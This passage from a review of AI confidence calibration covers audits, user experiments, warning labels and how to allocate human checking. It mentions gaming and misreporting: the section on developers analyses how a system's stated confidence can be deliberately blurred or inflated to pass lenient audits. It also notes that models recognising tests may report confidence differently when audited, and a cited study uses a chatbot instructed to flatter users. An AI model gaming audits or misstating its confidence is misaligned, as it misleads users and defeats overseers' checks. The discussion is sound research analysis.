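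In the rain example, suppose the auditor accepts an ECE of up to 0.05. The forecaster who wants people to act can then say "just over 70%" on about 700 days, although it rains on only 440 of them, or 63%. The user with the 70% threshold loses about 167 units by acting on all 700. If the auditor had allowed no error, this user would have broken even. A limit that looks strict can therefore still allow a real loss when a forecaster aims its errors at a particular group of users.

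The provider doesn't need to know the true probability for every case to do this. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* gives a method for learning from past examples which predictions serve the provider nearly as well as possible while passing a test. The test checks whether predictions are accurate on average whenever they lead a given user to a given action. With one user, the provider does almost as well as if it knew all the probabilities. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many different situations can arise, but the guarantee requires about 16 times as many to halve the error. The method works with a fixed set of data rather than a sequence of days, so it applies to one-off exams too. The paper's suggested uses are benign, such as wording a government agency's forecasts so that farmers plant a wider variety of crops.

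### What the test still protects

Jain and Perchet prove that people who take calibrated forecasts at face value have no swap regret in the long run, the same guarantee as in the theorem described earlier. This answers the objection that a test with so much slack is a poor guide to decisions. In the rain example, users of a calibrated forecaster end up with at least the 0 units they would get by ignoring the forecasts.

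But zero regret doesn't make forecasts useful. The 70% user who saw only "60%" and "40%" has no regret, yet is 167 units worse off than with truthful forecasts. A calibration audit protects people from being misled but not from being under-informed. Protection from being misled may matter more to someone who would lose a lot from a wrong answer, but a user with a moderate threshold may find the system useless if it leaves them under-informed.

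### How well this describes AI developers

These theorems are about idealised forecasters and sellers, and don't show that any AI developer has deliberately blurred its system's confidence. Redfin, the one company measured in this work, overstated its forecasts, as did most of the AI systems tested in earlier sections.

The present pattern of overconfidence is what the theory would predict when developers lose little by failing an audit. Jain and Perchet assume a penalty so large that failing is never worthwhile. Without that penalty, a developer who wants people to use more of its system's answers can simply state high confidence instead of being vague. Vagueness becomes the better strategy once failing an audit means losing sales or contracts. Overconfidence now is therefore little reason to expect that developers would avoid vagueness if audits had real consequences.

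Developers' motives also vary more than the models assume. A developer that earns money from usage resembles Guo and Shmaya's seller, and gains if weak answers share a label with strong ones. But if it sells to hospitals or banks, it may lose customers when its answers fail, which gives it a reason to label weak and strong answers differently. Competition could also encourage this, but only if customers can see which system's confidence sorts answers better, and they can't learn that from a published ECE.

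The theory also assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities, whereas an AI system may state the same confidence for everything because it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Blurring can also occur without anyone intending it. If training rewards a system for answers that people accept and penalises it only for poor average calibration, mixing weak answers with strong ones earns a higher reward. Training on the Brier score, where lower is better, discourages blurring. In the rain example, the truthful forecasts score 0.16 and the blurred ones score between 0.19 and 0.25.

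An auditor has to compare a model's stated confidence with its internals to tell whether it is withholding knowledge or lacks it. Alves and Vermeersch did this with their probe of a small Gemma model, and found information about its errors that its stated confidence left out. Their finding is not evidence of intent, but the same comparison would reveal stated confidence that had been deliberately made less informative. Outside auditors often lack the access to a model's internals that this requires. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the confidence they state in an audit may differ from what they state in ordinary use.

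## Do people decide better when an AI's stated confidence is accurate?

Researchers can use decision theory to calculate how much accurate confidence helps users who respond to it correctly, but only experiments can show whether real people respond that way. A clean test would give two groups the same AI answers, show one group inflated confidence scores and the other recalibrated ones, and compare their decisions. Few experiments do this, and most change something else too, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

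### Accurate confidence or better sorting?

The largest reported benefit comes from a study in Italy, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), which gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that suggested the right answer to 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right, little better than guessing.

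Suggestions with "calibrated" confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, and those with miscalibrated confidence raised it by 2. The odds that the paper reports can be converted into percentages, which show how strongly people responded to the labels:

| AI's confidence | Changed a wrong answer to the right one when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
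| High | 65% | 32% |
| Medium | 41% | 7% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

Most of the benefit came from people accepting right answers marked "high". Wrong suggestions could do little harm because people had usually got the puzzle wrong already, which also explains why miscalibrated confidence didn't lower accuracy overall. Confident wrong suggestions could have done much more damage among people who knew most of the answers.

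The 20 points don't measure the benefit of better calibration, because Fregosi and colleagues defined calibration differently from auditors. They called a single suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. Auditors measure calibration across a group of answers. If "high" confidence means a 75% chance of being right, a quarter of a system's high-confidence answers should be wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would count every one of those as miscalibrated.

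In effect, the study compared eight puzzles on which the AI was confident when right and unconfident when wrong with seven on which the reverse was true. (The other five had medium confidence.) The groups therefore differed in resolution as much as in calibration. Recalibrating a system after an audit adds no resolution, so it would not bring such an improvement. The two groups also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

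Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was on a four-point scale. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, whereas the calibrated and miscalibrated groups differed by only 0.12. Developers who rely on user ratings would therefore have more reason to make a system sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

An older experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), let people learn from the results of their bets over 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then found out whether it was. The questions were about invented things, such as a painting that doesn't exist, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

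The paper calls the AI's confidence in the ordinary rounds calibrated. It ran from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones, so every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. That is poor calibration (an ECE of about 0.27) but excellent resolution (an AUC of about 0.96). People who saw only ordinary rounds learned to use this confidence. In the last 20 rounds they judged 92% of the answers correctly, about as well as the best possible cut-off would have done. They got feedback after every answer, so they didn't need the numbers to be accurate.

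Another group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary rounds. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for the group that saw no such errors. After the bad rounds, they earned 4.0 cents a round instead of 5.2. Five right answers with very low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

The damage grew with the number of confident errors:

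| Confidently wrong answers | Earnings from round 19 on | Bets judged correctly, last 20 rounds | Average bet, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 188 cents | 88% | 6.4 cents |
| 5 | 158 cents | 90% | 5.3 cents |
| 9 | 118 cents | 84% | 5.8 cents |

Among people who saw the AI make five confident errors, judgement had almost recovered by the end, but they still bet less. Some distrust was reasonable at first. By round 15, a typical participant had seen the AI give about three right answers and five wrong ones with stated confidence above 70%. By round 60, the count would have been about 14 right and five wrong, so people remained cautious even though the evidence for caution had become much weaker.

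### Why exaggeration can help

In the experiment closest to a clean test, people decided better when the advice's stated confidence was less accurate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, changed only the confidence attached to the advice and kept the recommended answer the same. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm or guessed incomes from census data. They marked their answer and certainty on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was actually the average response of earlier participants, and its original confidence was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

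In the first round of data, people moved their marker only about half the time. They answered 64% to 73% of questions correctly on their own and 74% to 77% with advice. They knew the advice was about 80% accurate, and most would have done better by copying it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much, then used it to find the stated confidence that would lead to the most accurate final answers. That confidence was greatly exaggerated. When they showed it to new participants in the United States, accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks compared with the original numbers. In Britain, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, with 50 people on each task.

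An AI that exaggerates its confidence can correct for people giving its advice too little weight. Suppose you are 70% sure of answer A, and an AI with independent evidence is 80% sure of B. Its odds are 4 to 1 for B and yours are 7 to 3 against, so together they make B about 63% likely. If you give the AI's evidence half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of its odds, you treat 4 to 1 as 2 to 1 and stay with A. If the AI instead claims to be 94% sure, or about 16 to 1, you treat this as 4 to 1 and reach the correct 63%.

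The same exaggeration would mislead anyone who gives the AI full weight into concluding that B is 87% likely. A programmer with a decision threshold of 80% would then act and lose about 0.84 units on average. The experiment's accuracy scores couldn't show this kind of harm because they count all mistakes equally.

The study by Vodrahalli and colleagues also favoured exaggerated confidence in two other ways. The advice was usually better than the participants' own judgement, so getting them to follow it more was likely to help. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results because Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how trust changes over time.

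Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerating an AI's confidence may be dangerous when stakes are high, since people in their study often gave up right answers for confident wrong ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Still, their result is awkward for auditors, because the version that helped people more would have done worse in a confidence audit.

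In a related approach, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusts calibrated confidence numbers using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities, and reports better decisions. Such a display would also need an explanation, since the number shown would no longer be the chance that the answer is right.

### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

People with expertise of their own must combine an AI's stated confidence with their own judgment, which is harder than deciding whether to believe it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined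 opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's on average, but no closer on average to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, moved their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

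Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when the AI was unsure. Likewise, the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. By I. J. Good's theorem, free information can't be expected to harm someone who uses it correctly, so these radiologists must have used it incorrectly.

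Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, as Vodrahalli's participants had, and treated its probability as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make a judgement worse.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray, learns from the patient's history that it is an old scar, and puts the chance of the condition at 5%. The AI's estimate, based only on the shadow, is 40%. If the radiologist treated that estimate as independent evidence, they would raise their own to about 12%, even though the AI used nothing they hadn't already considered. Exaggerating the AI's confidence might correct the underweighting but make this second mistake worse.

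Agarwal and colleagues didn't compare calibrated with miscalibrated probabilities, so we can't tell from their study what an audit would add. The study does show that informative probabilities can fail to help skilled people who have had training with the system. They calculate that most cases would be better decided by either the radiologist or the AI alone than by a radiologist who sees the AI's probabilities.

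### What chatbot users make of a confidence label

Unlike the radiologists, chatbot users may not know what an AI's stated confidence refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence displays. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated "85%" could mislead someone who takes it to mean that the answer has been checked.

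The researchers then showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and some of the errors were serious, such as a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Depending on the group, the screenshot had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, sources with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra.

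On a five-point scale, people rated answers labeled high-confidence 0.15 points more accurate than answers labeled low-confidence. They also rated right answers about 0.15 points above wrong ones, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. If these effects add up, labels that always matched the truth would double the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers to 0.3 points, and labels that were always backwards would eliminate it.

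Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the type of indicator made no detectable difference. Confidence displays could still be useful, because in ordinary use people have to decide before anyone tells them the right answer.

Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 points after low confidence. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason for chatbots to state their confidence conservatively. But people shown high confidence probably started with more trust, which may explain part of the larger fall. The experiment also measured impressions rather than decisions, and nobody saw enough answers to learn how reliable a confidence label was.

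### Probabilities compared with explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues measured people's decisions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (revised August 2026). Participants worked on ten visual puzzles or ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each set. Groups of 20 people saw its answer alone or with extra information, such as a written explanation or its probability for each option.

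| Task and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 76% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 63% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes as those who saw explanations. But error correction did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = 0.055), and each correction rate is based on only 80 chances to correct a mistake. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, which could explain part of the gap.

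Even if the difference is real, the benefit was small. For every ten puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected about 0.85 more of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected 0.5 more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 60.5%, almost exactly what they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer.

The probabilities contained information that people didn't use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough above the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. They devised this rule after the experiment, so it needs to be tested on new people.

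On the LSAT questions, explanations were clearly better than probabilities. A likely reason is that readers can follow a written argument and find the faulty step, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. A probability gives readers a reason to doubt an answer but doesn't help them find a better one.

### Effects on people's own confidence

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on their decisions weakened the effect. Such a shift can make it harder for people to judge when to switch to the AI's answer.

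Sometimes the shift is useful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

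Only the group that had seen the overcautious numbers became better calibrated, with its calibration error (the reliability part of the Brier score) falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups. The novices started out far too confident, and seem to have learned to be more cautious in general without learning which cells were hard to classify. The test took place in the same session, so the effect may not last.

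Vodrahalli and colleagues found that overstating an AI's confidence improved decisions made with its help, while understating it improved novices' later judgements without the AI. The best way to display confidence therefore depends on the purpose, but someone who has to weigh the consequences of a mistake still needs accurate numbers.

### Where a benefit is most likely

The task matters because it determines what other information people have. In the betting game, confidence was the only clue, and people used it almost perfectly. Radiologists had an X-ray, their training and sometimes a clinical history, and had to work out how much of this the AI had already taken into account. Accurate confidence is easier to use when people can't judge the answer themselves, or when their own information is clearly separate from the AI's.

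Whether an AI's exaggerated confidence does harm depends on the user's skill. Someone who is right 65% of the time gains on average by copying an AI that is right 80% of the time, so exaggerated confidence may help by persuading them to follow it. The same persuasion harms someone who is right 90% of the time. That person needs stated confidence that identifies the few answers on which the AI is more reliable than they are.

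No format was best in every case. Most of Warren's interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the large experiment percentages led to slightly less trust than labels. The aim is for people to trust the right answers, so less trust isn't necessarily worse. A display should at least include an explanation of what its number means, because people interpret it in many ways.

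Feedback may matter most in whether people use an AI's confidence well. Participants in the betting game learned to use badly calibrated numbers because they saw the result of every bet. In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, people also found out the right answer each time, and they came fairly close to making the best use of the AI's confidence. Everyday users get much less consistent feedback. In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 81% recalled receiving inaccurate information in the past month, but respondents could report only the errors they had noticed. People who rarely find out whether an answer was right are the least able to tell whether the AI's confidence is accurate, and they also have the most to gain if it is.

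## Does telling people the audit's result help them?

Telling users what an auditor found might help those who can't judge an AI's confidence for themselves. Researchers at the National University of Singapore tested this in two experiments in 2024. Learning the findings made people warier of the AI but didn't noticeably improve their decisions.

### Two experiments with an AI that was right 70% of the time

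Each experiment had 126 participants in three groups of 42. For each photograph, they guessed whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. People choose the right city about 65% of the time without the AI.

The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. Only its confidence differed, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%, with individual figures up to 15 points higher or lower. The researchers called the 70% version well calibrated because its average confidence matched its accuracy. (This is a looser test than a calibration table, where every level has to match.)

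In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photos and then judged 30 more, without learning which answers were right. After the practice, the researchers asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

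The second experiment changed only the practice. Participants first saw a notice stating which kind of AI they had. They had to spend at least ten seconds on the page and confirm that they understood the notice. After each practice photo they found out whether their final answer was right, and at the end they found out how accurate they and the AI had been. The 30 main photos again came without feedback.

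| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration (no notice) | Recognised it (notice and feedback) | Accuracy gained from advice (no notice) | Accuracy gained (notice and feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, underconfident | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70%, well calibrated | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80%, overconfident | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

About three-quarters of the people who saw a notice of miscalibration understood it. With the overconfident AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The rate at which people failed to switch to a right answer from the AI rose from 73% to 80%. That rate seems to include photos on which they already agreed with the AI, so it overstates how much good advice they refused.

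The groups were small enough that a real benefit of up to about 4 points could have gone undetected. The people with and without the notice also came from separate experiments, so they weren't randomly assigned to see it or not.

### Why people didn't just correct the number

A rational user could have corrected the overconfident AI's confidence figures by subtracting 10 points, which makes their average match its accuracy, as the calibrated AI's did. In the first experiment, the calibrated AI helped its users by 4.7 points more than the overconfident one did, so a correct adjustment could have recovered roughly that much. People who got the notice and feedback did only 0.8 points better than those who got neither. For the underconfident AI, the corresponding differences were 5.4 and 0.5 points.

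The result for the underconfident AI is more surprising, because the notice meant that the AI's answers were better than its confidence suggested and that people should follow them more. Yet the people who read it trusted the AI's answers less than the group with the calibrated AI did, although both AIs were equally accurate. Trust in the AI's confidence and trust in its answers had a correlation of 0.65. People seem to have taken the notice as a sign that something was wrong with everything the AI produced. The researchers suggest that people judge machines by the social rules they use with each other, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

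The wording of the notice about overconfidence may be partly to blame. Its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who applied that gap would have read 80% confidence as a 60% chance of being right. That is below the 65% accuracy participants could reach alone, so they would have kept their own answer when the AI's was more likely to be right. A careful participant could have worked out the right correction from the practice feedback, but it covered only ten photos.

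People received the notice and feedback together, so we can't tell what effect either had alone. Feedback can teach people to correct an AI's confidence without any notice. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge, across 50 rounds, whether an AI had correctly picked the most common colour in a moving pattern of dots. The colours were equally common, so people had only the AI's confidence to go on. After each round, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

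| AI's confidence | Judged correctly, first ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No overall bias | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, confidence that was too high or too low cost people nothing. Li and Steyvers describe what they learned with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence c into the accuracy v that a person expects:

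log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The term b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, so a typical person took 50% confidence to mean about 65% accuracy, and 90% to mean about 89%. Each result changed both numbers, and surprising results changed them more.

Someone who learns that an AI is overconfident knows that b should come down, but not by how much. They can learn both the direction and the size of the change from fifty results. Ten are probably too few, since people with the overconfident AI were hardly better than chance in their first ten rounds. Learning was also easier here than in most real work, because someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

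When the confidence was reversed, 44% of people never learned to use it. Their w ended up near zero, meaning they had come to ignore the confidence. A calibration table would show such a reversal at a glance, so it might help most where people fail to learn from experience. But none of the experiments described here gave people one.

### Repair the display or publish a warning?

The second Singapore experiment comes close to comparing the two remedies directly, and people did better with accurate confidence than with inaccurate confidence and a truthful notice. Participants randomly assigned to an AI with accurate confidence gained 12.5 points from its advice, while those assigned to an overconfident AI with a notice gained 8.0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The group with an underconfident AI and a notice gained 7.0 (p = 0.003).

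So where a developer can repair the confidence, that looks like the better use of an audit, because nothing then prompts users to doubt the answers along with the confidence. An outside auditor usually can't change what appears on the screen, though. The person who most needs to read the audit may therefore be the developer, and a public warning may do more good by embarrassing the developer into a repair than by informing users. (That is a guess about developers, which these experiments didn't test.)

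The evidence that recalibration helps people is mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports an experiment in which 150 people saw forecasts of rain and 175 saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan. Recalibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It did not significantly change people's trust, and their decisions followed the recalibrated predictions about as closely as the original ones.

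This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment measured the correlation between the AI's probability and how strongly people acted on it, for example how likely they were to cancel an outdoor event. If a repair lowered every forecast by 10 points and everyone became a little less willing to cancel, the correlation would stay the same even though their decisions had changed. Participants also saw the outcome of every case, so they could learn to correct the original numbers themselves.

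A warning may still be worth having when the developer won't make the repair. The Singapore researchers think people need to know that an AI's confidence is unreliable, even if they trust it less as a result. Their measure of success also counted all mistakes equally. A programmer who loses four times as much from accepting a wrong answer as from rejecting a right one might prefer to accept fewer of both. The researchers also recommend making clear that unreliable confidence doesn't imply poor answers. A notice could do this by giving the figures: "When this system states 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time, which is better than most people manage alone."

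### Labels and stated accuracy

A good audit result may have little effect on users. In a study in Singapore, people who learned that their AI was well calibrated and also got feedback scored about the same as people who got neither (12.5 points against 11.9, a difference well within chance). They also followed the AI about as often. Most people had probably already assumed that its confidence was accurate.

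Research on certificates gives no clear answer. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect and research on online shops in which a seal did raise trust. It also describes a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system. If this holds for AI, labels make the most difference to systems that look least trustworthy, so it matters how hard they are to get. In the interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body to stop companies from inventing their own labels. Another concern was that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

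Warnings can change what people think of an AI without changing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

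But people who saw the banner were afterward about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no banner. The margins of error allow for a small effect, up to about 0.2 standard deviations on how right people felt. The banner warned about flattery and gave people no number to correct. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an audit label by asking users how much they trust the system.

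*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people answered LSAT logic questions or estimated quantities from images. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting of the words the AI was unsure of each reduced over-reliance in some cases. Neither generally made people better at telling good advice from bad, and some groups became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

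Telling people a system's overall accuracy is simpler than explaining its calibration. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that stating accuracy can make people rely on a system more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in each prediction did.

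People who are told how accurate an AI is may rely on it more but still far too little. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37% of the questions right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was anywhere near as accurate as usual, they would have done much better by copying it every time. The study was small, as its statistics imply about 27 participants.

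### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, so a job applicant may never see them.

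The Act does not require a system's stated confidence to be calibrated. EU banking law comes closer to such a requirement, because banks that use their own models to decide how much capital they need must base their estimates of default on long-run default rates.

Users who relied only on a declared accuracy figure would be no better off than with a system that gives every answer the same confidence, because neither distinguishes safer answers from riskier ones.

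For ordinary chatbots, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner saying so ("This chatbot is AI, not human") and detected no effect on anything they measured.

### Whether people know their own ability

An AI's confidence, even when accurate, is only useful to people who know roughly how good their own judgement is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 participants also saw an AI's estimate. They learned beforehand that the AI was calibrated, and more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

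That is much like telling users that a system has passed its audit. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. But the AI alone did better than about 94% of people working without it, and 68% of those who had its help would have done better by copying its answers.

Overconfidence explains part of this. Nearly 80% of people working alone overestimated their accuracy, and the average person's confidence was 10.6 points too high. Someone who is right 65% of the time but believes it is 76% will keep their own answer when an AI accurately reports 70% confidence. They will then get five fewer answers right in every hundred such questions than if they had used the AI's answers. They would have accepted the AI's answer if it had inflated its confidence to 80%.

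An AI's exaggerated confidence can offset users' overconfidence in their own judgment, which may help explain why it improved people's decisions in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Correcting the AI's confidence could therefore make some overconfident users do worse, at least until they learn how good their own judgment is.

Caplin and colleagues estimate that, among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more from the AI. People with low ability and an accurate view of it gained nearly 10 points, while those with high ability and an inaccurate view gained about 3. The AI also narrowed the range of performance across the middle half of people from 5.8 points to 3.9. The researchers calculate that this range would have shrunk to 2.3 if everyone had known their own accuracy, because the weakest performers tended to misjudge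 themselves the most.

Overconfidence hurt people mainly when the AI was right, and underconfidence mainly when it was wrong. Similarly, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. In one part of the experiment by Li and colleagues, people didn't choose between their own answer and the AI's, because the more confident of the two automatically supplied the final answer. Even then, the worse a person's calibration, the lower the pair's accuracy tended to be (a correlation of −0.43).

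People may be able to learn to judge themselves better. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested three methods on 241 people who guessed from a short profile whether someone earned over $50,000. Thinking of reasons their answer might be wrong improved people's calibration, but they found it tiring. Feedback on their accuracy and confidence also improved calibration, and they didn't mind it. Betting on their answers had no clear effect on calibration. People who had no training gave their own confidence the best ratings, although it was the least accurate.

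Ma and colleagues then gave 57 people the feedback before they worked with a calibrated AI that was right 75% of the time, and compared them with 60 people who got no feedback. Those given feedback under-relied on the AI less and their final answers were more accurate, but over-reliance didn't change significantly. They were already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, and didn't improve significantly after seeing it. Since the feedback came with extra practice at guessing incomes, much of the benefit may have come from the practice.

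The trained group also chose the more confident answer more often, whether it was their own or the AI's. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Ma and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the AI's calibration before trying to improve the users'.

Similar feedback helped less in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025). In the first study, 90.6% of 128 people were overconfident at the same income task. In the second, 159 people got feedback on their answers and learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Those who then continued without an AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Those who had an AI's help became more accurate, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people copying its answers and confidence too readily. Apparently,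 most people can accept that they are overconfident, or that an AI is, and still not know how much to adjust.

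## When is it better to check the answers instead?

If a reviewer corrects an AI's wrong answers, users don't have to adjust for its confidence. But checking answers takes the same expert time as grading them for a confidence audit, so anyone with limited expert hours has to decide how to divide them between the two.

### One reviewer and 1,000 answers

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200 and correct any errors. If the 200 answers with the lowest confidence contain 70 of the errors, checking those catches far more than the 20 or so that the reviewer would catch by checking 200 at random.

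The reviewer could also set aside 50 checks for an audit. By checking a random sample of 50 answers, the reviewer would catch about 5 errors and leave about 95. If 60% of those are among the 150 least confident of the remaining answers, the reviewer would catch another 57 by checking those 150.

| How the reviewer uses 200 checks | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | about 20 | about 80 |
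| All on the least confident answers | 70 | 30 |
| 50 at random, then 150 on the least confident of the rest | about 62 | about 38 |

The audit reduces the number of errors caught by about 8 (or 13 if the auditor leaves the errors in the random sample uncorrected), but the reviewer learns something about the answers that nobody checked. Finding 70 errors among the 200 least confident answers doesn't show whether less confident answers are more likely to be wrong. The other 800 answers might contain 30 errors, or they might contain 280, which would be the same error rate as in the 200. A random sample of 50 from all 1,000 answers would contain about 5 errors in the first case and 17 or 18 in the second.

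The reviewer can't use the sample to make much finer distinctions. Five errors in 50 answers could mean anywhere from about 30 to 220 errors in the whole batch. The reviewer can do slightly better by checking the 150 least confident answers first and drawing the 50 from the other 850. This catches about as many errors, and the whole sample comes from answers that would otherwise go unchecked. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives similar advice to researchers who use AI to label job postings. In its example, a random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 that the AI should have flagged but didn't, so the paper recommends looking for such misses where they are most likely.

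Catching 70 errors takes very good resolution. The next table uses Li and Steyvers's bell-curve model of confidence.

| AUC of the confidence | Errors caught, 200 least confident | Errors caught with a 50-answer audit | Share of unchecked answers that are wrong (no audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 28 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 42 | 39 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 57 | 53 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 76 | 71 | 3% |

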